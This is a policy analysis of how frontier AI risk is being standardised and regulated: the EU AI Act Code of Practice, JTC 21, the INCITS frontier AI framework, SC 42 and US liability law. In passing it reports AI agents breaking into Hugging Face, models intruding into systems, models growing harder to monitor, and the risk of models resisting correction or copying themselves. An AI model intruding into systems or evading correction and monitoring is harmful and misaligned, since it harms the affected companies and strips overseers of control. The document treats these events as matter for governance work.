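The Commission assesses standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the company's "competence or resources".

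A formal objection does little to fix a standard that omits a hazard, because the objector has to show that the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. Each AI Act standard must list those requirements in an annex and state which relevant ones it leaves out, so an objector has few grounds to challenge an omission the committee has declared.

### What the Commission asked for

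The European Commission's current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. These correspond to Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43 of the AI Act, which apply to high-risk systems. (The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman starts the list at Article 10, probably by mistake, since Article 9 is the one on risk management.) The request does not cover Articles 53 and 55, which contain the duties for general-purpose models.

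The request requires JTC 21 to protect public interests "such as health and safety and the protection of fundamental rights", which include democracy and the rule of law. A member who proposes a clause must therefore connect it to one of these interests, which is easy if the clause concerns mass death. The greater obstacle is that the standards must address risks from the design of high-risk systems "in view of their intended purpose". JTC 21 can discuss how an AI safety component in a power grid might fail, but the request doesn't cover the developer of a chatbot that a criminal uses to attack the same grid.

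The list also influences which experts the committee looks for. The Commission instructs CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection, but not in biosecurity or AI systems that resist control. A member who raises those subjects can expect colleagues to ask how they relate to the request.

On the other hand, the request can settle a question before a committee debates it. It prescribes the same definition of risk as Guide 51, so the sceptics in JTC 21 could not replace that definition with the one in ISO 31000. The Commission had already found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty, partly because that standard uses a different concept of risk. The request is also the source of the narrow reading of "state of the art" in the draft risk management standard, which lets a developer dismiss very recent tests.

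### Why the largest models were not in the request

The Commission wrote its first request in May 2023, before the AI Act was final. It based the request on its 2021 proposal, which sorted AI systems by use. According to European Parliament Research, the Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models while negotiating the Act.

The Commission could have added those models when it replaced the request in June 2025. It updated the legal references and the deadline but kept the scope. By then the Code of Practice was almost finished.

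A standard could not have been ready in time anyway. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models applied a year later. A standard requested on the day the Act entered into force would have taken effect around the end of 2027 if it had progressed at the same pace as EN 18286, the quality management standard.

The Act allows standards for these models. Article 40, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, extends the presumption of conformity to them and requires the Commission to issue standardisation requests "without undue delay". For general-purpose models it adds "as applicable", which gives the Commission some room to argue that it is too early to request standards.

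### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The strictest part of the Code applies to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would reach that total in about a month.

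The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, started the drafting on 30 September 2024. It appointed the 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nine of them wrote the safety and security chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has warned publicly about loss of control, and Marta Ziosi, who later led the research on open problems in frontier AI risk management.

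More than 1,000 people and organisations could comment on the Code. *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act* lists academics, independent experts, model providers and civil society among those taking part. The chairs published three drafts and revised them in response to comments, without holding a vote. Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, says the AI Office has the decision-making power. The Code was due in May 2025 and appeared on 10 July. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that it was adequate, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Ten of the Code's 12 commitments are in its safety chapter.

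The chairs drew partly on the AI Act when they chose the risks. One of its recitals, part of the explanatory text at the start of the law, mentions chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of control. The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research, but neither was on the mandatory list by the third draft.

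*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension over whether systemic risk should focus on extreme harms or give equal weight to others, such as threats to fundamental rights. In the compromise, the Code acknowledges five broad kinds of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, but names only four specific ones:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model makes an attack or accident easier or more destructive.
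- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for instance on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A signatory has to assess the code's four specified systemic risks for every model with systemic risk, whatever its executives think of them. It must also consider discrimination when it looks for further risks, but it may decide not to treat discrimination as systemic.

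Like the European risk management standard, the Code fixes the list of hazards but sets no numerical limits on risk. Each developer decides and justifies which level of risk is acceptable, and may not proceed if its model exceeds that level.

### The Code compared with a committee

The Code took much less time to write than a standard would have, partly because it left many details to be settled later. Commitment 8, for example, requires a developer to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The interpretation of this commitment was still in question more than 15 months after the Code appeared, when the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a legal analysis and a checklist. The AI Office has also held a workshop on who is qualified and independent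 enough to serve as an external evaluator, covered in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In JTC 21, experts would have had to settle more of these details before publication.

Expertise was easier to find for the Code because the AI Office could choose the chairs, whereas a standards committee gets whoever has the time, the money and a national body willing to nominate them. But choosing the experts also influences the result. A sceptic could fairly say that a group including Bengio was never likely to drop loss of control from its list of risks, and that if the AI Office had appointed Yann LeCun instead, the Code might have left it out.

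A standards committee has a better claim to legitimacy in one respect, because national standards bodies vote on its drafts. Nobody outside the Commission could vote down the Code while the experts were drafting it, and the member states were involved mainly at the end, through the AI Board. Rights groups have particular reason to complain. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* finds almost no reference to fundamental rights in the Code's list of named risks, only a very limited one under manipulation. These groups have colleagues in every JTC 21 working group and would probably have done better there.

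Neither the Code's drafting process nor JTC 21's is clearly safer from lobbying. A company that wanted to weaken the Code had to persuade nine people and one office in Brussels. In JTC 21 it would have to win over a working group and then enough national bodies, although it could also get its way by delaying the work. The Code's three drafts were public, so anybody could see that discrimination had moved off the mandatory list, even if they couldn't see who had asked for that. Working drafts in JTC 21 are confidential, so outsiders are less likely to notice a similar change there.

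### Who signed the safety chapter

By early 2026 the Code had 29 signatories. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

The number of signatories overstates how many companies the safety chapter affects, because most of its commitments matter only to developers of models with systemic risk. A small firm can sign without having to test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. But the chapter covers nearly all the best-known American frontier developers, and no standards committee has achieved that for a text that mentions loss of control.

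Meta still has to comply with Article 55, which requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya lets a company show compliance by "alternative adequate means". In practice, the AI Office may still judge companies by the Code. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so this account is informed but not official.

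Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but not a presumption of conformity, and the AI Office can still disagree that the company has complied. Both the Commission and European Parliament Research reserve that presumption for harmonised standards, although *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* states that signing brings it too.

In early 2026 the AI Office set up a taskforce of signatories, which it chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports on the meeting of 17 July. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office discussed how information about a model's real-world use could complement pre-release tests. Such information could help with failures too rare to appear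 in those tests, provided someone recognises them.

If the taskforce ends up settling what the Code means, its weakness will be that its members are the companies that have to comply. The tobacco companies' research organisation had a similar advantage over ISO's tobacco committee. But a regulator chairs the taskforce's meetings and can reject an interpretation that is convenient for the companies.

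### What enforcement has added

The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday and Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

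One set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluation and post-release monitoring. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the information a company supplies is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

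The first requests came soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic had disclosed intrusions by its own models. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

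The AI Office can ask about something that happened last month. An auditor checking a certificate would struggle to do this, because the audit follows the standard's text, which JTC 21 would have finished years earlier. The AI Office can also use the answers to check whether signatories took loss of control seriously when they assessed it. A developer that rated the risk as negligible in the spring will find it hard to defend that assessment after its agents attacked another company in July.

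Enforcement is still at an early stage. In an open letter also covered by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to become able to check claims about computing power and test results, and they want the Commission to use all its powers, up to fines and removing a model from the market. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asks for expert advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. These could help the EU check such claims if they give outside evaluators closer access to a developer's models and staff.

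### Late standards and postponed ones

The rules for high-risk systems were meant to come first, because the Commission had requested standards for them in 2023. But the 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI postponed most of these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. After missing even the extended deadline of August 2025, CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, but by 21 October they had published only EN 18286.

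The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule because they depended on a Code that the AI Office controlled and that was two months late rather than two years.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are published. If the duties applied only once the standards were ready, a company that disliked the duties could postpone them by prolonging disputes in the standards committee, JTC 21. With fixed dates, delay mostly hurts companies that want a presumption of conformity. However, lawmakers have already moved the dates once, so they put less pressure on the committee than they otherwise would.

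The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, a month before the planned publication of the risk management standard. The Commission will probably extend the request, as it extended the first deadline, but it could also use a new request to change the scope.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to test the Code before asking for standards for general-purpose models. He wrote that the delay could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030, and that technical advances and changes in the law could make such standards less relevant.

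European Parliament Research confirms that the Commission had still not issued a request in October 2026, and Bertuzzi's date now looks optimistic. If the Commission sent a request on 1 January 2027 and JTC 21 worked as fast as it did on EN 18286, the standard would take effect around June 2030. If the standard took six years, the average for European standards, it would take effect in 2033. JTC 21 could in theory begin without a request, but in September 2025 the Technical Board paused new projects unrelated to the existing request.

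Waiting leaves developers unsure whether following the Code will satisfy the AI Office. But it has an advantage for safety, because a committee should then start with several years of experience with the Code, including records of which assessments failed to predict the incidents of 2026.

### If a committee took over the Code

If the Commission asked JTC 21 to turn the safety chapter into a harmonised standard, some of the four named risks would probably be easier to standardise than others, judging by who sits on the committee and what it would take to turn each risk into a verifiable requirement.

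| Named risk | Likely supporters | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Security experts, who already have a working group | A requirement with tests |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Frontier developers that already test for them, and a few non-profits | A requirement to assess, with each developer's own limit |
| Harmful manipulation | Consumer and rights groups | A requirement, perhaps widened to include discrimination |
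| Loss of control | A few non-profits and some developers | A recommendation, or an example in an informative annex |

Biological weapons also pose a practical difficulty. The public has a right of access to harmonised standards, so the committee could not include the questions used to test whether a model can help grow a pathogen. It would have to refer to a secret test and say who keeps it. The Commission's checklist calls for reproducible tests, but there is no agreed test for loss of control.

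The checklist could also affect Commitment 8, which requires a developer to give its risk managers enough staff, money, information and computing power. The checklist discourages requirements on a company's resources. JTC 21's standard on company organisation, EN 18286, passed the assessment, but the Act requires a quality management system. Article 55 contains no such requirement, so a company that disliked the commitment would have a credible legal reason to propose deleting it.

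Much would depend on how the Commission worded its request. If it only asked JTC 21 to cover "systemic risks", the members could argue for a year about which ones. The committee could not drop any of the four risks if the request listed them, because the standard would then fail the Commission's assessment, just as it would if the committee chose its own definition of risk. The Commission can more easily specify the risks than the depth of each requirement, because it has told the Ombudsman that technical content is up to the standards organisations.

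The existing Code would help supporters of strict requirements too, because most frontier developers have already signed it. If the committee reached no agreement, the Code would remain, so a sceptic who blocked the draft would keep loss of control on the Code's list of risks and deprive companies of the presumption they wanted. But a weak standard could be used to argue for weakening the Code, since under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office is to encourage a review of codes "in light of emerging standards", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

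The worst result would be a weak clause that the Commission accepts. Suppose the standard says a developer "shall consider whether the model might resist correction" and claims to cover the Article 55 duty to assess that risk. A developer with one line in its minutes about the question would then be presumed to comply, and the AI Office would have to prove that it had broken the law, whereas today the developer has to make its own case for compliance.

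If the standard left out loss of control and its annex said so, Article 40 would limit the presumption of conformity to the risks the standard covered. The AI Office could enforce the remaining obligations directly. A committee member who worries about loss of control should therefore prefer a stated omission to a clause that requires almost nothing, at least while the AI Office is willing to use its powers.

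## Standards projects devoted to frontier AI

Supporters of a standard on catastrophic risk can start a separate project whose scope takes the danger as given, without waiting for the Commission to send JTC 21 a request. Participants then don't have to argue about whether the subject belongs in the project. INCITS, which develops information technology standards in the US, opened such a project in 2026.

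### The INCITS framework

ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced the project, INCITS 594202x, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI", on 16 June ("202x" is a placeholder for the publication year). It will cover the whole process of managing risk for the most advanced general-purpose systems. ANSI describes the risks as threats to public safety and security, such as biological threats and advanced cyber threats.

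Our clause on biological weapons would fit this scope without argument. A clause on models that resist correction might still have to be argued for, because the announcement does not mention loss of control. The closest it comes is a remark by Rohit Israni, who chairs INCITS's AI committee, about "increasingly autonomous and capable systems". The scope therefore takes as given the risks that sceptics find easier to accept, but leaves open whether it includes loss of control, which they find hardest to accept.

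ANSI lists no formal backers, but the Frontier Model Forum is a prominent supporter, and its executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project in ANSI's announcement. The Forum is a non-profit funded by frontier developers. In March 2025 it listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Frontier Model Forum, 2025).

The Forum had asked for something similar nine months earlier. NIST was preparing a "zero draft" on testing AI, a first text that NIST writes with public input and then offers to a standards body. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked NIST to add separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI and contribute the result to SC 42. It argued that a developer can list in advance what to test in software that diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray, but not in a general-purpose model, which may have abilities nobody anticipated. The Forum recommended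 its own technical reports as source material, including one on capability tests and one on outside assessment.

The INCITS project draws on similar material. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), the agenda for a conference in Denver on 29 July, links the project to "the risk management processes published by leading developers", presumably their frontier safety frameworks. Meserole moderated the session on the project, with speakers from NIST, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley.

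The agenda calls the framework "newly approved", but this almost certainly means that the project was approved, not a finished text, since ANSI was inviting people to help develop the text six weeks earlier. ANSI's summary of the conference, *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), reports no draft, and INCITS does not seem to have published one since. Speakers discussed using capability thresholds and threat modelling (working out who might attack, and how) in place of data that does not exist yet. They also discussed how to write a standard abstract enough to last. An abstract text would remain usable through several generations of models, but a requirement such as "use suitable methods to assess biological capabilities" would give an auditor very little to check.

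### Who may join, and who is likely to

ANSI invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society. INCITS is open to any organisation or individual that signs a membership agreement and pays the fees, so both SaferAI and the consultant who advises banks could join.

The project seems to belong to INCITS's AI committee, which is also the US mirror committee for SC 42. According to INCITS's *AI*, the committee's officers in May 2024 came from Israni's company CertientAI, Google, Accenture and Microsoft. The participants INCITS listed a month earlier included IBM, Nvidia and Lockheed Martin, as well as the tractor maker John Deere and the health care company Kaiser Permanente. Firms like the last two mostly use AI and do not build frontier models, so the committee may after all contain people who doubt the hazard.

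They would have little reason to fight, though, because the standard would not apply to John Deere and the consultant's clients would not have to pay for any paperwork. The members who care could go straight to the engineer's question of which test to run and what score should count as "substantial help". US law also gives genuine standard-setting some protection from antitrust claims, which, as O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung point out, makes it a less risky way for competing developers to work together on safety.

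The drawback is that the people with the strongest reason to attend work for the companies the standard would cover. ANSI's long-standing criteria offer some protection against this. No single interest should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes a safety standard, or a majority on any other committee. If the Forum's six members each held a seat and counted as one interest, the committee would need at least 12 other members if INCITS classified the framework as a safety standard, but only six if it didn't. If a committee falls short, ANSI (2025) requires outreach to find more members, but this may not find anyone with the time to attend.

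Balanced voting also does not determine who supplies the first draft. Cigarette makers did their technical work in CORESTA and had ISO's tobacco committee endorse it, and developers could do the same with the Forum's reports. The comparison is not entirely fair to the Forum, because the tobacco companies disputed that their product caused disease, whereas the Forum says openly that advanced models could lead to irreversible, large-scale harm.

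The Forum advised NIST that testers should measure marginal risk against "other available applications and resources, including non-AI tools", and its members might propose something similar to INCITS. If "applications" includes competitors' models, this would bring back the "boiling frog" problem, in which the baseline rises with every release, unless INCITS fixed the baseline at what people can do without AI.

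The Forum also proposed that tests for biological risks involve life scientists with advanced degrees and hands-on laboratory experience. This requirement was stricter than those in most AI standards. It would improve the tests, but smaller competitors would find it harder to afford.

The project looks worth supporting despite the conflict of interest, because the realistic alternative for now is no American standard on the subject. Independent members would probably do the most good by concentrating on the baseline and on whether developers must publish the reasons for their thresholds, since a company could write a weak clause on either without appearing to deny the risk.

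### The preliminary item in SC 42

SC 42 has also begun a more general project. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), the page for a podcast recorded in May, says that Gealy leads a new preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. Gealy, of SaferAI, also edits SC 42's document on red teaming and benchmarking.

Unlike the titles of most AI standards, the project's title mentions models as well as systems, so the work could cover what a model can do before anyone decides how to use it. But the title doesn't mention frontier AI or catastrophe, so a member who thinks "safety" means preventing robots from hitting people could join in good faith, and the familiar argument about catastrophic risk could start again.

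"Preliminary" means that the committee has agreed to explore the subject but has not committed to publishing anything. A simple majority of SC 42's participating members can add a preliminary item. A full proposal needs two thirds, so 17 of the 49 members could block one if all of them voted.

If SC 42 registered the item shortly before the podcast, its 24 months end in the spring of 2028. A proposal that passed then could reach its final ballot as late as 2031, or 2030 if it passed in the spring of 2027. There is no public sign so far that SC 42 has voted on a proposal.

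Its chances are probably better than these numbers indicate. A preliminary item gives Gealy time to find out what the sceptics would accept before anyone has to vote, and he already knows the procedure from his other project. The group could also aim for a Technical Specification, which needs fewer votes than a full standard. It seems less likely that the text will contain limits for catastrophic risk, since SC 42 left numbers out of the proposal for its red-teaming document.

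The two projects may eventually connect, because INCITS's AI committee, as the US mirror committee to SC 42, could submit the American framework there as a starting point for an international one. Other countries would then debate a draft based on the practices of a few American companies.

### Fort's three groupings of countries

Another way to reduce disagreement is to choose which countries take part. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) compares three possible groups. She wants AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to play a central role in each.

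The first group is the original signatories of the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, which are the EU and ten countries, including the US, the UK, Japan and Singapore. The second is either those signatories plus China, or the US and China alone. The third is SC 42 in its current form. Fort rates each group on how quickly it could write and revise standards (responsiveness), how widely others would accept them (legitimacy) and how much its members know (expertise).

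| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| US, with or without other signatories, and China | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All SC 42 members | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

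Fort would have the smallest of the multi-country groups set thresholds because its members have similar values and a similar appetite for risk. Those countries could later submit the result to SC 42. Like the INCITS strategy, this plan seeks agreement among participants who share a premise before taking the text to those who don't, but it involves governments instead of companies. It has a similar weakness, because a country that had no part in choosing a threshold may see no reason to accept it.

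The ratings are one author's judgement, and the "low" for SC 42's expertise seems too harsh. Fort gives that rating because the members are general standards organisations, but these organisations send outside experts, including Gealy. SC 42 has also gained legitimacy by Fort's measure, growing from 39 participating countries when she wrote to 49 a year later.

### What the institutes and China have done since

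Fort's first group depended on the American institute, which has changed considerably. According to Schlenoff (2026) in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*, the government re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. Its work now includes assessing the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI. NIST also renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a new focus on innovation and adoption. The consortium has more than 280 member organisations.

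CAISI has the expertise that Fort expected. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements* (2026) dates CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to 5 May 2026. According to CIO Dive, these build on earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release. CAISI is therefore well placed to know what a threshold for biological or cyber capabilities should look like. But NIST (2026) describes such agreements as voluntary, and CAISI has not used this experience to publish a threshold that all developers could follow.

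Its main standards project, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The initiative began in February and is meant to help industry develop standards on security, identity and interoperability (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Schlenoff told the Denver conference in July that no consensus standards for agents existed yet. That same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Rules on how an agent identifies itself and what it may access could make such an attack easier to trace and stop, so this work may reduce the risk of losing control, although nobody presents it that way.

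The institutes have cooperated, but on a smaller scale than Fort proposed. Their international network completed its first best-practice document in Seoul in July 2026, which gives guidance on evaluation but sets no thresholds. Singapore took its testing project to SC 42 instead of a smaller group. The best evidence for Fort's "high" rating for responsiveness is that the EU produced its Code of Practice in under ten months without the other signatories.

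A joint US-Chinese standard still looks far off. One of the goals on Schlenoff's slides is to position the US "to dominate in the AI technical standards arena", which is hard to reconcile with co-writing a standard with China. China has meanwhile developed its own documents through TC260, its national cybersecurity standards committee.

TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) sets numerical thresholds of the kind SC 42 avoids. A provider needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of those tested. The questions mostly concern political content and discrimination. A 95% refusal rate would be far too low for questions about biological weapons, since a model could answer one dangerous question in 20 and still pass. In the same document, TC260 also tells providers to watch for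 models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in making biological or chemical weapons. The second version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025) discusses weapons and loss of control at greater length, but only as guidance.

Chinese and American standard-setters have each written about biological misuse without first agreeing on anything. Fort's example for this pairing, an incident response plan, still seems the most promising place to start, because neither government would have to accept the other's threshold.

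### Can standards move the leading developers?

All these projects assume that a standard would change what frontier developers do. O'Keefe and colleagues argued for this while NIST was still writing its AI Risk Management Framework. They reason that safety requires finding measures that make catastrophic failures less likely and getting every frontier developer to adopt them. Lawmakers rarely work out such measures themselves. In the US, safety experts tend to settle on good practices, a private standards body turns some of them into a standard, and a law may then refer to it. If people who worry about advanced AI stay out of the process, lawmakers may find no suitable standard to use.

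O'Keefe and colleagues admit that industry can capture standards bodies and that their procedures are slow. They suggest considering a new ANSI-accredited body dedicated to the safety of very advanced AI. Its bylaws would limit it to that subject, and it would revise standards quickly, publish them for free, and state how much each one reduces the worst risks. INCITS 594202x has the accreditation and some of the focus, but it depends on a general body whose usual subjects include data storage and biometrics.

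Peter Cihon, who had written an earlier report on AI standards, supported most of this in a reply to O'Keefe and colleagues but raised a limitation of standards: "it's difficult for them to influence the vanguard." Standards usually spread what the best companies already do to everyone else. If nobody yet knows how to keep a very capable model under control, there is no best practice to spread.

The INCITS project fits Cihon's description well, since it starts from what leading developers have published. How much such a standard reduces risk depends on which developers the risk comes from. Suppose five careful developers each contribute one unit of risk and five careless ones each contribute ten. A standard that brings the careless developers up to the level of the careful ones cuts the total from 55 units to ten. But if the careful developers' models are so much more capable that each contributes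 ten units, while each careless developer contributes two, halving the risk from the careless developers cuts the total only from 60 units to 55.

Biological misuse may be closer to the first case. The ability to help an amateur grow a pathogen is no less dangerous in a tenth company's model than in the first, and companies behind the frontier will probably reach it within a few years. Loss of control seems closer to the second, because the most capable models are the most likely to escape correction. Cihon's objection is therefore strongest for the risk that the INCITS announcement leaves out.

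A standard could also keep the leading developers from backsliding on safety. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the pro-regulation advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. A company can change its own framework at any time, but it would have to go through a committee to change an American standard. It could still stop following the standard, though customers and journalists would then have a clear event to ask about.

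### What could give the texts force in the US

The US has no direct equivalent of the EU's presumption of conformity, so an INCITS standard would depend on other laws, contracts and the courts. ARI counts three states with frontier AI laws: California, New York and Illinois. It argues that neither these laws nor any current federal proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risk.

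California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but it names no particular standard. It settles part of the argument over definitions by treating a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. New York rewrote its own law along similar lines, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

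The Californian law could still make a standard binding indirectly. A developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework says the company follows INCITS 594202x, the state can penalise it for not doing so. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly in response to this law, which suggests that companies adapt their documents to it. The risk of penalties also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

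Auditors would benefit from a standard too. California asks developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not make them hire any. A state that required audits would have to say what auditors should check, and it could refer to the INCITS text if that text contained verifiable requirements.

Other American AI laws have already named documents of this kind. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, let a company rely on ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Texas gives some protection to companies that follow NIST's guidance on generative AI. Neither law was written for catastrophic risk, but there is no obvious legal obstacle to naming a frontier AI standard in a law once one exists.

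Congress may provide the strongest route. ARI (2026) wants to hold developers' frameworks to minimum federal standards, and complains that the Trump administration has been holding back model releases on "unspecified criteria". O'Keefe and colleagues note that federal policy has long preferred private consensus standards to ones written by agencies. If Congress set a minimum, the INCITS framework would be an obvious candidate. That possibility gives companies a good reason to join the committee early and keep the requirements modest.

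Even without new legislation, someone harmed by a model could sue its developer for negligence. The claimant would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Causation could be difficult to prove when a criminal used the model. To decide what counts as reasonable care, American judges sometimes use a rule from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss.

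Suppose a test costs $1 million and would halve the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident. If that chance is one in 1,000, the test saves $5 million in expected losses, so skipping it is negligent. If the chance is one in 100,000, the test saves only $50,000. The court therefore faces the same disagreement about probability as the standards committee. A published standard would help the claimant prove negligence, because the claimant could point to a test that the industry considered normal.

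Even a recommendation can matter in court, because a jury can hear that the developer skipped a test its own industry recommended. Supporters who fail to make a clause a requirement, worded with "shall", therefore still gain something by keeping it in the main text as a recommendation.

Following the standard would help a developer's defence but would not guarantee that the defence succeeds. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them at the time. The court decided that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Frontier developers could face the same finding if they all agreed on a weak test.

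The threat of a lawsuit works best for accidents that a developer could pay for. Once the damages exceed what the developer is worth, a higher death toll costs it nothing more. The same limit weakens insurers' incentives.
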